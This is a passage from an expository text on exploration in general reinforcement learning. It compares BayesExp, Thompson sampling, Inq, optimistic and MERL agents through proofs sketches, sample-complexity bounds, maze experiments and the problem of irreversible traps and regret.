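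BayesExp does worse when there are many irrelevant facts. Suppose a room contains 10,000 closed boxes, each holding a red or a blue ball with equal probability, and the colours never affect the reward. Opening a box provides one bit, which is more than the right lever can offer, so BayesExp opens nearly all of them before it starts to focus on reward. A Thompson sampler never opens one, because doing so is never part of an optimal policy. Measuring information gain stops an agent from watching noise, but the agent still values useless facts as much as useful ones.

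BayesExp and Thompson sampling can both escape a dogmatic prior. Suppose one departure would reveal whether the punishment is real. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that departure would provide about 0.44 bits of information, so BayesExp departs almost immediately. With $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, it would provide only 0.00002 bits. If there is nothing else to learn, a threshold of $1/\sqrt t$ doesn't fall that low until about step two billion, whereas a Thompson sampler needs only about a million draws. Like Thompson sampling, BayesExp ignores how much reward the agent would lose if the punishment were real.

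Lattimore and Hutter's 2014 version of BayesExp explores more selectively. It assumes geometric discounting and a finite class of $K$ environments. The agent considers only the Bayes-optimal policy and the policies that are optimal in some environment it hasn't rejected. It explores if, for one of these policies, some remaining environment's predictions differ too much from the mixture's. It keeps a running total of each environment's squared differences from the mixture and rejects the environment when the total gets too large. Like a Thompson sampler, this agent leaves the boxes closed.

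Because the class is finite, the agent can eventually stop exploring, and Lattimore and Hutter bound the total number of bad steps. For two environments and a discount of 0.9, their theorem implies that, with probability at least 95%, the gap exceeds 0.1 on at most about 30 million steps. This bound is very loose for a choice between two levers, but it grows only slightly faster than linearly in $K$. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant and one logarithmic factor.

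## Can an agent end up optimal at every step, and how do these agents compare in tests?

BayesExp and Thompson sampling explore by committing to a plan for a whole horizon. When the agent starts such a plan, its value can fall well below the best attainable value, and in some environments this keeps happening forever. Neither agent is therefore strongly optimal, since that requires the gap between the two values to go to zero.

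Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can meet this standard in all computable environments, but nobody knew whether a randomised one could. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved that their agent Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, if its horizon is bounded.

### Expeditions

An expedition of $m$ steps is a complete plan for $m$ steps, with an action for every series of percepts that might come up. For each length $m$, Inq works out which expedition has the highest expected information gain. It also considers the best expeditions that it could have started up to $m-1$ steps ago, which would still be under way. Each of these plans recommends an action for the current step, and Inq takes that action with probability

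$$\rho=\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V_{\mathrm{IG}}\right\}.$$

Here $V_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information gain that Inq expected from the expedition at its starting point, and $\eta$ is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

The first term caps the probabilities so that they add up to at most 1. Expeditions of length $m$ have $m$ possible starting points, so their combined probability is at most $1/(m(m+1))$. Summing these bounds over all lengths gives $\frac12+\frac16+\frac1{12}+\dots=1$.

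| Length of expedition | Cap for each expedition | Cap for all expeditions of this length | Chance of choosing the same expedition at every step, at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/12 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | 1/110 | about $4\times10^{-31}$ |

The second term makes Inq explore more when there is more to learn. Suppose $\eta=1$ and the agent gives environments A and B weights of 0.3 and 0.7. One pull of the right lever has an expected gain of 0.236 bits, so the one-step expedition gets probability 0.236. When A's weight has fallen to 0.001, the expected gain is only 0.0012 bits, and the probability falls with it.

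Inq decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition, so it has to make the same unlikely choice $m$ times in a row to complete one. But if it had to finish every expedition it started, its value would plummet infinitely often.

The path that may open at an unknown time shows how a Thompson sampler and Inq differ. With a discount of 0.9, the Thompson sampler's gap at the halfway point never fell below 0.045. Inq usually turns back at that point. If it explores with probability 1% at each step, its gap there is about 0.009, and the gap shrinks further as that probability falls. Inq can still reach the end of the path, because it may explore twice in a row.

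### Why Inq's value converges

The proof starts from the fact that there is only a limited amount of information to gain. Suppose the best expedition of length $m$ has probability $\rho$ at some step. This probability stays the same throughout the expedition because it depends only on the gain expected at the start, so Inq completes the expedition with probability at least $\rho^m$. The expedition's expected gain is at least $\rho/\eta$, so Inq's expected information gain over the next $m$ steps is at least $\rho^{m+1}/\eta$ bits.

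Inq uses the slightly steeper version of the standard prior, which has finite entropy, and it can't expect to learn more than that entropy in total. Adding up the gains therefore gives a finite limit. Expeditions that start at neighbouring steps overlap, which adds a factor of $m$, and dominance carries the limit over from the agent's beliefs to the true environment $\mu$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_t\rho_t^{\,m+1}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)} .$$

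A sum of non-negative terms can be finite only if the terms go to zero, so with probability 1, $\rho$ goes to zero for every length $m$. The cap for a given length is fixed, so the expected information gain must go to zero.

The total probability of exploring must also go to zero, even though there are infinitely many expedition lengths. The caps keep the combined probability of long expeditions small (at most 0.5% for those of 200 steps or more), and there are only finitely many shorter lengths, each with a probability that goes to zero. The decline can be slow. With $\eta=1$, if no recent plan had an expected information gain above a thousandth of a bit, Inq may still explore up to 14.5% of the time. At a millionth of a bit, the limit is about 1.5%. In general, the limit falls only with the cube root of the information still to be gained.

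Next, the proof shows that Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action. This follows from the inequality used for knowledge-seeking agents, because even the most informative plan of $m$ steps is now expected to yield almost no information. A pure knowledge seeker reaches this point by always exploring, whereas Inq only needs a positive chance of completing each informative plan.

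The last part of the argument shows that good predictions lead to high value. Because the horizon is bounded, there is a fixed number $m$ such that the next $m$ steps always carry nearly all the discount weight. Over those steps, Inq's value estimates for the optimal policy and the Bayes-optimal policy are both nearly correct, and its estimate for the Bayes-optimal policy is at least as high. Inq follows the Bayes-optimal policy for all $m$ steps with probability close to 1.

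For a discount of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01, $m$ is 44. Ignoring rewards after $m$ steps and using slightly wrong predictions each add an error of at most 0.01. Each error enters the argument twice, so together they add at most 0.04. If the exploration probability is below 0.0001, exploring adds about 0.004, so the gap is at most 0.045. Smaller margins give smaller gaps, and the bound eventually holds at every step.

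### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't specify how long any of this takes. The inequality above does limit how often Inq can expect large gains from an expedition, but the limits are enormous. If the prior has an entropy of 10 bits, $\mu$ starts with a weight of 0.01, and $\eta=1$, the best three-step expedition could stay at its cap for about five billion steps, and the best ten-step expedition for about $3\times10^{37}$. Cohen and colleagues leave to future work a bound on Inq's regret, which is its total loss compared with the best informed policy.

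Inq is also incomputable. Cohen and colleagues say this is unavoidable in the full class of environments, even for a policy that randomises. Inq can be computed for a finite class, and perhaps for any class whose members a program can recognise.

The bounded horizon may be a deeper restriction. Inq's prediction errors over the next $k$ steps go to zero for any fixed $k$. But an agent that looks further ahead as it ages needs accurate predictions over a growing number of steps, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq would fail in this case. They also "tenuously suspect" that no far-sighted agent can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but they have no proof.

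The question still seems to be open. Kim and Lee's 2026 theorem for AIQI also assumes a bounded horizon, and the impossibility proofs for growing horizons cover only deterministic policies.

### Knowledge seekers in a maze

These guarantees all concern the infinite future, so they don't show which agent learns faster. There have been few experiments. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes its tests as the only non-trivial ones of AIXI's variants up to then. They use the AIXIjs software, and Aslanides's thesis on AIXIjs describes them more fully.

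The standard test is a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, and at each step it moves in one of four directions or stands still. It observes only which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. Hitting a wall gives a reward of −10, and a step on an empty tile gives −1. One tile is a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent is there. The agent can't tell the dispenser from an empty tile until it receives that reward.

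The agents used one of two models:

- In the *known-maze model*, the agent knows the layout and knows that there is exactly one dispenser, but not where it is. Each possible location is one hypothesis, so there are at most 100.
- In the *tile-by-tile model*, the agent has separate beliefs about every tile. It has to discover the walls as well as the number of dispensers and how often they pay.

One experiment put a source of random percepts next to the starting tile of the maze. The two surprise-seeking agents, called Shannon and Square after their measures of surprise, stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring. The agent that seeks information gain ignored the noise and explored normally, as the theory predicts.

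In the ordinary maze, Aslanides measured the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 50 runs.

| Agent | Known-maze model | Tile-by-tile model |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Surprise (Square) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Surprise (Shannon) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the known-maze model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The information seeker then wanders at random, while the surprise seekers stay at the dispenser because its rewards are the only unpredictable events in the maze. In the tile-by-tile model, an agent that finds a dispenser learns nothing about the other tiles, so it still has a reason to look at them.

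The difference between the two surprise seekers on the right probably comes from the planning software much more than from their goals. The software requires a maximum utility as an input, but Shannon's measure of surprise has no upper limit. Aslanides had to choose one arbitrarily, which distorts the plans of the agent that uses Shannon's measure.

### Reward seekers in the same maze

The Bayes-optimal agent clearly beat Thompson sampling in the known-maze model, although only Thompson sampling is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. In 50 runs, the Thompson sampler never found the dispenser before step 50.

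There are two reasons for this. First, when the Thompson sampler draws a location, it goes there and waits until it is time to draw again. Four steps without a reward rule out a dispenser with more than 99% confidence, so most of a long wait is wasted. Second, if the location is too far away for the planner to reach, the agent does nothing useful until the next draw. A shorter horizon would reduce the waiting but put more of the maze out of reach, and Aslanides found no good compromise. The Bayes-optimal agent avoids both problems because each empty tile it visits makes the unvisited ones, including those nearby, more likely to hold the dispenser.

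Thompson sampling takes less computation because it plans in one environment instead of all of them. When both agents had 100 milliseconds per action and a planning horizon of 10, the gap between them narrowed.

Thompson sampling in turn beat Q-learning with 5% random actions. Q-learning rarely found the dispenser, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps. This isn't a clean test of random exploration, because Q-learning treated all places with the same surrounding walls as one place, which put it at a disadvantage however it explored.

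Cohen and colleagues used the same software to compare Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling. They ran each agent 50 times on grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 tiles, with one dispenser that gave a reward with probability 0.75. The discount was 0.99, the planning horizon was 6 steps, and $\eta$ was 1. On the smaller grid, all three agents performed about equally well. On the larger one, Inq matched BayesExp, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that on the larger grid, the Thompson sampler more often sampled a dispenser location beyond its planning horizon, in which case it acted at random. Inq and BayesExp always had an incentive to move toward tiles they hadn't visited.

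### Planning six steps ahead

All of these programs approximate the best plan with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible futures and concentrates on the plans that look promising. The standard setting was 600 simulations per decision, each 6 steps long. With a discount of 0.99, the next 6 steps carry only 6% of the total discount weight, so the planner leaves out the other 94%. The far corner is at least 18 steps from the start in the smaller grid and at least 38 in the larger one.

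Lengthening the horizon doesn't help much by itself, because it also requires far more simulations. With five actions, there are 15,625 possible sequences of 6 steps and about 244 million of 12.

The planner limits even an agent that knows the true environment. In the maze, this informed agent earned less than the theoretical optimum because it wasted simulations on plans such as going left, right, left and right again. Aslanides also tested the agent on a chain of states where a reward of 1,000 required six steps of patience. It found the best policy only when its planning horizon was at least 6.

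Contrary to what exact planning would lead us to expect, the Bayes-optimal agent did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it gave one with probability 0.75, although a reliable dispenser is easier to identify. According to the 2017 paper, one unrewarded visit ruled out a tile completely when the dispenser was reliable, and soon too little expected reward remained within six steps to guide the agent.

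Both surprise seekers also collected more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, even though they aren't designed to seek it. It helped them that the only source of noise was also the only source of reward, but this doesn't explain why they beat an agent that was seeking reward. Giving the Bayes-optimal agent 2,000 simulations per decision didn't change the result, and Aslanides left it unexplained. One possible factor is that every run used the same maze. Bayes-optimal actions give the highest expected value across all the places where the dispenser might be, but another agent can do better when the dispenser is in one particular place.

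The two accounts of the AIXIjs tests disagree about which model the Bayes-optimal agent did better with. The thesis reports that the agent earned considerably less with the tile-by-tile model than with the known-maze model, while the 2017 paper reports that it did significantly better with the tile-by-tile model. Both give the same explanation, that the tile-by-tile model leaves the agent more to learn.

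Computing power also affects the results in Kim and Lee's tests. Their approximation of AIXI ran only 40 simulations per decision on a four-by-four grid, and they note that it can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

### Mazes that are too easy

Even with better planning, these mazes wouldn't test asymptotic optimality. In the known-maze model, the dispenser's location is the only thing to learn, which is at most 6.6 bits of information on the smaller grid. Thompson sampling can't use the tile-by-tile model because it needs an explicit list of environments to draw from. Once an agent in the known-maze model receives a reward, it has nothing left to learn, so Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson sampler all stop exploring for good. From then on, each would be optimal at every step if it could plan perfectly. The test can therefore show which agent finds the dispenser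 sooner, but not whether an agent keeps returning to suboptimal actions.

The mazes also lack the features that make exploration hard in the theory. Standing still on an empty tile loses as much reward as searching, so the agent gives up no safe reward by exploring. Nothing changes at an unknown later time, and the agent can always walk back.

The agent's behavior in a larger maze with several dispensers matches the theory more closely. In an example from the 2017 paper, the Bayes-optimal agent explored much of a 20-by-20 maze, settled at a mediocre dispenser in the lower part, and never found the better one near the top.

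## How fast can an agent learn if it assumes the best or the simplest?

We can't tell from a theorem about the limit whether an agent will act well after a thousand steps or only after a trillion. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice we usually care about more immediate behaviour.

A stricter standard limits the number of steps on which the agent's value is more than a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable value. An agent has sample complexity $\Lambda$ in a class of environments if, in each of them, this number exceeds $\Lambda$ with probability below some small $\delta$, such as 5%. The same $\Lambda$ must work for the whole class, so a designer can state it without knowing which environment is the true one.

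Even a bound on the number of bad steps doesn't limit how late they can happen. If two environments are identical until step one million, no agent can tell them apart before then, and some of its bad steps may come that late.

### Assuming the best

Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, give a simple agent with such a bound. It starts with a finite class of deterministic environments and repeats three steps:

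1. Discard every environment that has made a wrong prediction.
2. Among the rest, find the environment and policy that together have the highest value.
3. Follow that policy until the environment makes a wrong prediction.

Suppose there are 10 environments, the discount is 0.9 and the margin is 0.01, so the effective horizon is 44 steps. Let $\nu$ be the environment the agent is acting on, and suppose $\nu$ makes no wrong prediction in the next 44 steps. The agent then receives exactly the rewards that $\nu$ predicts for those steps, and all later rewards together carry less than 0.01 of the weight. The true environment $\mu$ is never discarded, so the agent chose $\nu$ over it, which means that $V^*_\nu\ge V^*_\mu$. Therefore

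$$V^\pi_\mu\;\ge\;V^*_\nu-0.01\;\ge\;V^*_\mu-0.01 .$$

A larger gap is possible only during the 44 steps before a wrong prediction. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least one environment other than $\mu$, so there are at most 9 wrong predictions and at most $9\times44=396$ steps with a larger gap.

The proof also needs $\nu$ to keep the highest value while the agent follows it, which it does under geometric discounting. A surviving rival has predicted the same rewards as $\nu$ since the start. If the rival had a higher value from now on, the plan of acting as before and then switching would have given it a higher value at the start too, and the agent would have chosen the rival instead.

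After the last wrong prediction, the agent is exactly optimal at every later step, by the same argument without a margin. It is therefore strongly optimal in every finite deterministic class, even though it never randomises.

In the earlier example, an agent can take action 0 for a reward of 1/2 or test whether action 1 has started to give a reward of 1. Suppose this switch comes at one of steps 100, 200 and so on up to 900, or never. The optimistic agent always assumes the earliest switch time it hasn't ruled out, so it tests action 1 at each possible time until it finds the switch. If the switch never comes, each of the nine tests causes a gap above 0.01 for 16 steps, for a total of 144 steps. If the switch does come, the agent finds it immediately.

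A Bayes-optimal agent can fail even in a class of two environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, describe a line of six squares. The first square gives a reward of 0, the next four give −1, and the last gives either 1 or −1. With a discount of 0.9, walking to the end is worth 0.31 if the last square gives 1. If it gives −1, the agent has to walk back, and the trip is worth −0.61. A Bayes-optimal agent that considers both cases equally likely expects −0.15 from the trip, so it stays on the first square and never learns what the last one gives. An optimistic agent assumes the last square gives 1, so it walks there.

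Adding a third environment with a huge reward on the last square would make the Bayes-optimal agent go too. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the Bayes-optimal agent becomes strongly optimal if, from some time on, its mixture never underestimates the best attainable value, $V^*_\mu$. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value, so if the estimate is also at least $V^*_\mu$, the policy must be nearly optimal. By Orseau's theorem, no universal prior can satisfy this condition in every computable environment.

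An agent can also be optimistic about several priors at once, for example one for each of several programming languages. It acts on whichever prior gives the highest value, and only one of them has to give a high enough value at any time, so one dogmatic prior among them can't stop the agent from exploring. If a departure has a value of 0.09 under the dogmatic prior but 0.9 under an ordinary one, the agent departs.

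Sunehag and Hutter argue that it can be rational to assume the best. Under the usual axioms for betting, an agent must evaluate every bet with a single probability distribution. Sunehag and Hutter relax these axioms so that an agent may accept either side of the same bet. The agent then acts on a set of distributions and takes a bet if any of them makes it look favourable. They justify this by pointing out that an agent faces its bets one at a time and sometimes learns the outcome only by betting, so what it learns early can increase its later earnings.

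### Ruling out many environments at once

A bound proportional to the number of environments is poor if the environments share parts. Ten levers that each always pay 1 or always pay 0 give 1,024 possible environments. But there are only 20 "laws", such as "lever 3 pays 1", and each environment consists of ten of them. One failed pull refutes a law and eliminates every environment that contains it. Sunehag and Hutter prove a bound that counts laws instead of environments. For a 44-step horizon, it compares as follows:

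| Levers | Environments | Laws | Bound from environments | Bound from laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 308 | 132 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 45,012 | 440 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | 46,137,300 | 880 |

The agent behaves the same way under either bound. The second bound is lower because its proof accounts for what the agent can learn from one failure.

### When results are random

In random environments, observations may never strictly contradict a wrong hypothesis. The optimistic agent therefore discards an environment when the probability of the history under that environment falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability under any environment. It also reconsiders its choice at every step, because an environment's value can now fall even if the environment hasn't been refuted.

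This rule might discard the true environment after unlucky observations. For any rival environment, take the probability it assigns to the observations and divide by the probability the true environment assigns to them. This ratio is a martingale that starts at 1, so it has a probability of at most $z$ of ever reaching $1/z$. With 10 environments and $z=1/900$, the probability that any of the nine rivals ever causes the rule to discard the true environment is at most 9/900, or 1%.

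If the true environment $\mu$ is never excluded, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimal value and stays there. Every other environment either loses its probability and is excluded, or eventually assigns the agent's policy nearly the same value as $\mu$ does. The highest value among the remaining environments is at least $V^*_\mu$, and the agent receives nearly that much.

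With the original two levers and $z=0.01$, the optimistic agent acts on environment A, where the right lever gives more reward, until failures outnumber successes by four. If A is true, it abandons the better lever with probability 1/256. A Bayes-optimal agent that gave A a weight of 0.3 needed a discount of 0.999 to be this persistent. If B is true, the optimistic agent takes about 6.7 pulls to give up and loses about 2 units of reward. It behaves this way at any discount, even one at which the Bayes-optimal agent would never try the right lever.

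### A bound for noisy environments

The 2012 paper gave no limit on the number of bad steps in random environments. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, proved one for every finite class, using a different agent called MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning). MERL looks for disagreement between its models:

1. For each policy that is optimal in some remaining model, it finds the models with the highest and lowest estimates of the reward over the next horizon.
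2. If the largest difference between two such estimates exceeds $\varepsilon/4$, it follows that policy for the whole horizon and compares the reward it receives with both estimates.
3. Otherwise, it takes one step of the policy that is optimal in the first remaining model.

MERL keeps a running total of each model's errors in predicting reward, because no history ever recurs and so it can't estimate transition probabilities by counting. For the true model, these errors average zero. When two models disagree by more than $\varepsilon/4$, at least one is wrong by more than $\varepsilon/8$. MERL discards a model when its total error over $n$ tests is too large to attribute to chance. The threshold for this grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt n$.

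For $N$ models, with values between 0 and 1, the number of bad steps is at most of the order

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\,\varepsilon},$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors. (The paper lets values run up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its formula has $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator.) It takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests to distinguish an error of size $\varepsilon$ from chance, and each test lasts about one horizon.

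The theorem's constants are so large that, for 10 models, a discount of 0.9, a margin of 0.1 and $\delta=5\%$, it allows more than ten trillion bad steps, compared with 198 for the optimistic agent in a deterministic class of the same size. On most of these steps, MERL isn't exploring but probably soon will be, which already lowers its value. Much of the bound's size comes from the method of proof. For two models at the same settings, the theorem allows close to two trillion bad steps, whereas Lattimore and Hutter's 2014 theorem for BayesExp allows about 30 million.

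The dependence on $N$ is unavoidable in general. Lattimore and colleagues consider a choice between $N$ actions, one of which is slightly more likely to lead to a good state. An agent has to test them all, and no algorithm can have a sample complexity of a lower order than

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log\frac1\delta .$$

An agent can do much better in a class that offers a shortcut, but neither MERL nor the optimistic agent is guaranteed to use it. In the example with 1,000 levers and a sign that shows which one gives a reward, the optimistic agent ignores the sign for the same reason a Thompson sampler does, but it spends only one step on each wrong lever instead of 44.

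MERL chooses its tests by how much the models disagree, not by how much reward is at stake. Sunehag and Hutter object that it would test an option worth between 0 and 0.3 even if another option were certain to be worth 0.9, but the published algorithm wouldn't, because the first option isn't optimal in any model. They combine optimistic choices with MERL's rule for discarding models, and prove a similar bound for an agent that cares only about the next reward. They only conjecture the bound for agents that look further ahead.

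### Infinite classes

A bound can exist for infinitely many environments if finitely many of them can approximate the rest. Lattimore and colleagues define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. If the class is compact under this distance, for every $\varepsilon$ a finite number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ covers it. A modified MERL tests whole balls instead of single environments, and the bound then holds with $N$ as the number of balls, for a margin of $2\varepsilon$.

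For example, suppose a lever pays 1 with an unknown probability between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, changing this probability by 0.01 changes any policy's value by at most 0.1, so 50 balls of radius 0.1 cover the whole range. Ten such levers would need up to $50^{10}$ balls, or about $10^{17}$, on the same grid, although an agent could learn about each lever separately. Markov decision processes can also be learned in parts, and algorithms designed for them do far better than the general bound. Leike cites one whose sample complexity grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states, up to logarithmic factors.

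The class of all computable environments isn't compact, and no agent has a finite sample complexity in it. Consider environments that pay 1 whenever the agent's action matches the next bit of a hidden sequence. Let the first $n$ bits be arbitrary and all later bits 0, so that each of the $2^n$ sequences is computable. If we choose the first $n$ bits by tossing a coin, then at each of these steps, with probability at least 1/2, the agent gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less. With a discount of 0.9, its gap at such a step is at least 0.05. Call these steps bad. On average, at least half of the first $n$ steps are bad, so with probability at least 1/3, at least a quarter of them are. Some sequence must be at least this bad for the agent, and $n$ can be as large as we like. The argument also covers randomised and incomputable agents.

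An agent may still make only finitely many errors in each environment. Inq does so if its horizon is bounded, because its gap converges to zero, but no single bound on the number of errors holds for all environments. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem implies that every deterministic policy makes infinitely many errors in some computable environment.

A class that isn't compact can still have a bound if the agent randomises. Suppose an action can become the better choice at any step, or never. An agent that tests the action with probability 1/1,000 at every step never loses much by testing, and it has a 95% chance of finding the switch within about 3,000 steps of it happening. A deterministic agent has no such bound, because it would have to stop testing at some point in case the switch never comes.

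For countable deterministic classes, Sunehag and Hutter let the optimistic agent start with a few environments and gradually add more. Once the true environment is included, each later addition can cause at most two horizons of bad steps, so adding environments slowly keeps errors rare. But it can also delay the addition of the true environment. If environment number $n$ joins at step $2^n$ and the true one is number 40, it joins only after about a trillion steps, and there is no limit on the agent's errors before then.

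### Assuming the simplest

A minimum-description-length agent acts as if the true environment is the simplest one that the evidence hasn't ruled out. It resembles the burst-exploring agent of 2011 without the bursts of exploration, so in a deterministic class it also changes its model only finitely often.

But the number of refutations doesn't limit the number of bad steps. If action 1 always gives a reward of 0 in the simplest model, the agent never takes it and never discovers that it actually gives a reward of 1.

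The agent learns well if acting on each model tests it. In one of Aslanides's experiments, each model placed a dispenser at a different location in a maze, and models with closer locations counted as simpler. The dispenser gave a reward on every visit, so one visit could rule out a wrong location. The agent searched the maze row by row. This suited the test because the dispenser was in one of the first places on the agent's list. A Bayes-optimal agent that gave all locations equal weight moved deeper into the maze before it had finished searching the beginning.

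The minimum-description-length agent failed when the dispenser gave rewards only some of the time. If the dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.75 at each step, 20 unrewarded steps in a row have a probability of about one in a trillion, but are still possible. An agent that rejects a hypothesis only when it is strictly refuted may therefore stay on the wrong tile forever.

The remedy is to penalise models that make the evidence improbable. Instead of minimising complexity alone, the agent minimises

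$$K(\nu)+\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(h)},$$

which is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the percepts with the model's help. Each unrewarded step on a supposed dispenser adds 2 bits. After six such steps, the agent prefers any model that expected no reward there and is less than 12 bits more complex, provided the two models explain the rest of the history equally well. The penalty lets the agent abandon a bad model in a noisy environment, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to try an action that its current model wrongly considers worthless.

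### Prizes that may be traps

An optimistic agent has that reason to try an action even when trying it is a bad idea. Suppose staying at home always gives a reward of 0.9. Going through a door gives a reward of 1 forever in one of ten environments, and 0 forever in the other nine. If all ten are equally likely, going through the door is worth 0.1 on average. The optimistic agent goes through it anyway, because 1 is the highest value in any environment it hasn't ruled out. It would do the same if the door led to 0 in a million environments and to 1 in only one.

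If the door is a trap, the agent makes exactly one bad step, because its gap is zero once it is trapped. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes an agent could minimise its sample complexity by entering a trap immediately instead of making many errors while it learns. They consider this a flaw in the criterion.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest that an agent could first be pessimistic and exclude every action that leads to disaster in some environment it hasn't ruled out, then choose optimistically among the rest. This agent would stay at home, and the error bounds would apply only to its remaining choices. The rule doesn't help in one of Hutter's examples, where one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It would exclude both actions, although it has to take one.

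## What does exploration cost when mistakes cannot be undone?

Hutter gave the example with two unmarked actions in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In one of its two possible environments, taking action 0 at the first step brings a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does later, while action 1 brings 0. In the other environment, the rewards are swapped. Hutter calls the two outcomes heaven and hell.

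An agent that knows its environment earns $m$ over $m$ steps. If an agent doesn't know its environment and takes action 1 with probability $p$, it expects to lose $pm$ in the first environment and $(1-p)m$ in the second. At least one of these losses is $m/2$ or more, so over 1,000 steps every policy has an expected loss of at least 500 in one of the two environments. More intelligence doesn't help, because the agent gets no evidence before it has to choose.

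This loss is the agent's regret, the expected reward it gives up by not having followed the best informed policy from the start. Leike and colleagues define it over $m$ steps as

$$R_m(\pi,\mu)=\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu\Big[\sum_{t=1}^m r_t\Big].$$

Regret is the undiscounted total of all losses since the first step. Theorists usually call a class of environments learnable if some agent has sublinear regret in all of them, meaning that its average loss per step goes to zero. If one of 1,000 levers always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, an agent that tries them in turn loses at most 999 in total. The heaven and hell environments are much simpler, but they aren't learnable.

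In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007), Hutter proposes counting a wrong first action by AIXI as a single error instead of a loss of $m$ rewards, because "One shouldn't blame somebody too much who makes a single wrong decision" without the information to make the right one. Asymptotic optimality doesn't count the error at all, since an agent in hell has a gap of zero from the second step on, just like an agent in heaven.

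### When eventual optimality keeps regret low

Even without traps, regret depends on how long it takes to undo a mistake. For Markov decision processes, Leike and colleagues cite a lower bound on worst-case regret of the order of $\sqrt{DSAT}$ over $T$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The diameter $D$ is the expected number of steps to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, so a trap makes it infinite. For 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 20 and a million steps, the bound is about 20,000, or 2% of the largest possible reward.

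General environments may have no states that an agent can return to, so Leike and colleagues use a condition on values instead. An environment is recoverable if

$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_\mu[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})]\,\Big|\to0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty .$$

The first term is the best attainable value at step $t$ if the optimal policy $\pi^*$ has acted until then. The second is the best attainable value if some other policy, possibly the worst, has acted instead. In a recoverable environment, an agent that switches to the optimal policy late still gets almost all of the value. Hell violates the condition as badly as possible because the difference stays at 1.

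Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as the environment. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in one place, and a bad policy can leave it ten steps away, with no reward on the way back. With a discount of 0.9, those ten steps carry 65% of the remaining weight at every step, so the loss never shrinks and the environment isn't recoverable. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, they carry about 5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step one million. The loss shrinks toward zero, so the environment is recoverable. In general, if the horizon grows without limit, every finite Markov decision process in which some policy leads from any state to any other is recoverable. Levers are recoverable with any discount function, because earlier pulls don't change their rewards.

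Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret. The theorem requires discount weights that are always positive and never increase, and a horizon that grows more slowly than $t$.

To see why it holds, compare the agent with any rival policy from some late step $t$ on. By recoverability, the best attainable value is nearly the same whether the agent or the rival has acted so far. The agent achieves nearly that value on average, and the rival can't achieve more. So from every late step on, the rival's expected advantage in discounted reward is below some small $\varepsilon$. The remaining task is to get from discounted to undiscounted reward. If the advantage stays below $\varepsilon$ from step $t_0$ on, the regret over $m$ steps is at most

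$$t_0+\varepsilon m+c\,H_m(\varepsilon),$$

where $c=(1+\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$ is only slightly more than 1. The agent may lose everything before $t_0$, then an average of $\varepsilon$ per step, and then about one more horizon at the end. For a discount of 0.9, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $t_0=10{,}000$ and a million steps, the total is about 20,000, or 2%. As $m$ grows, the first and last terms become negligible compared with $m$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like, the average loss goes to zero. Nobody knows $t_0$ in advance, so the theorem gives no rate.

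The conditions on the discount function rule out agents that have good values but collect little reward. If every second step had a weight of zero, an agent could throw away all the reward on those steps without lowering its value. If the horizon grew in proportion to $t$, the agent could keep spending a fixed share of it on exploration. The horizon may therefore have to grow, but not too fast:

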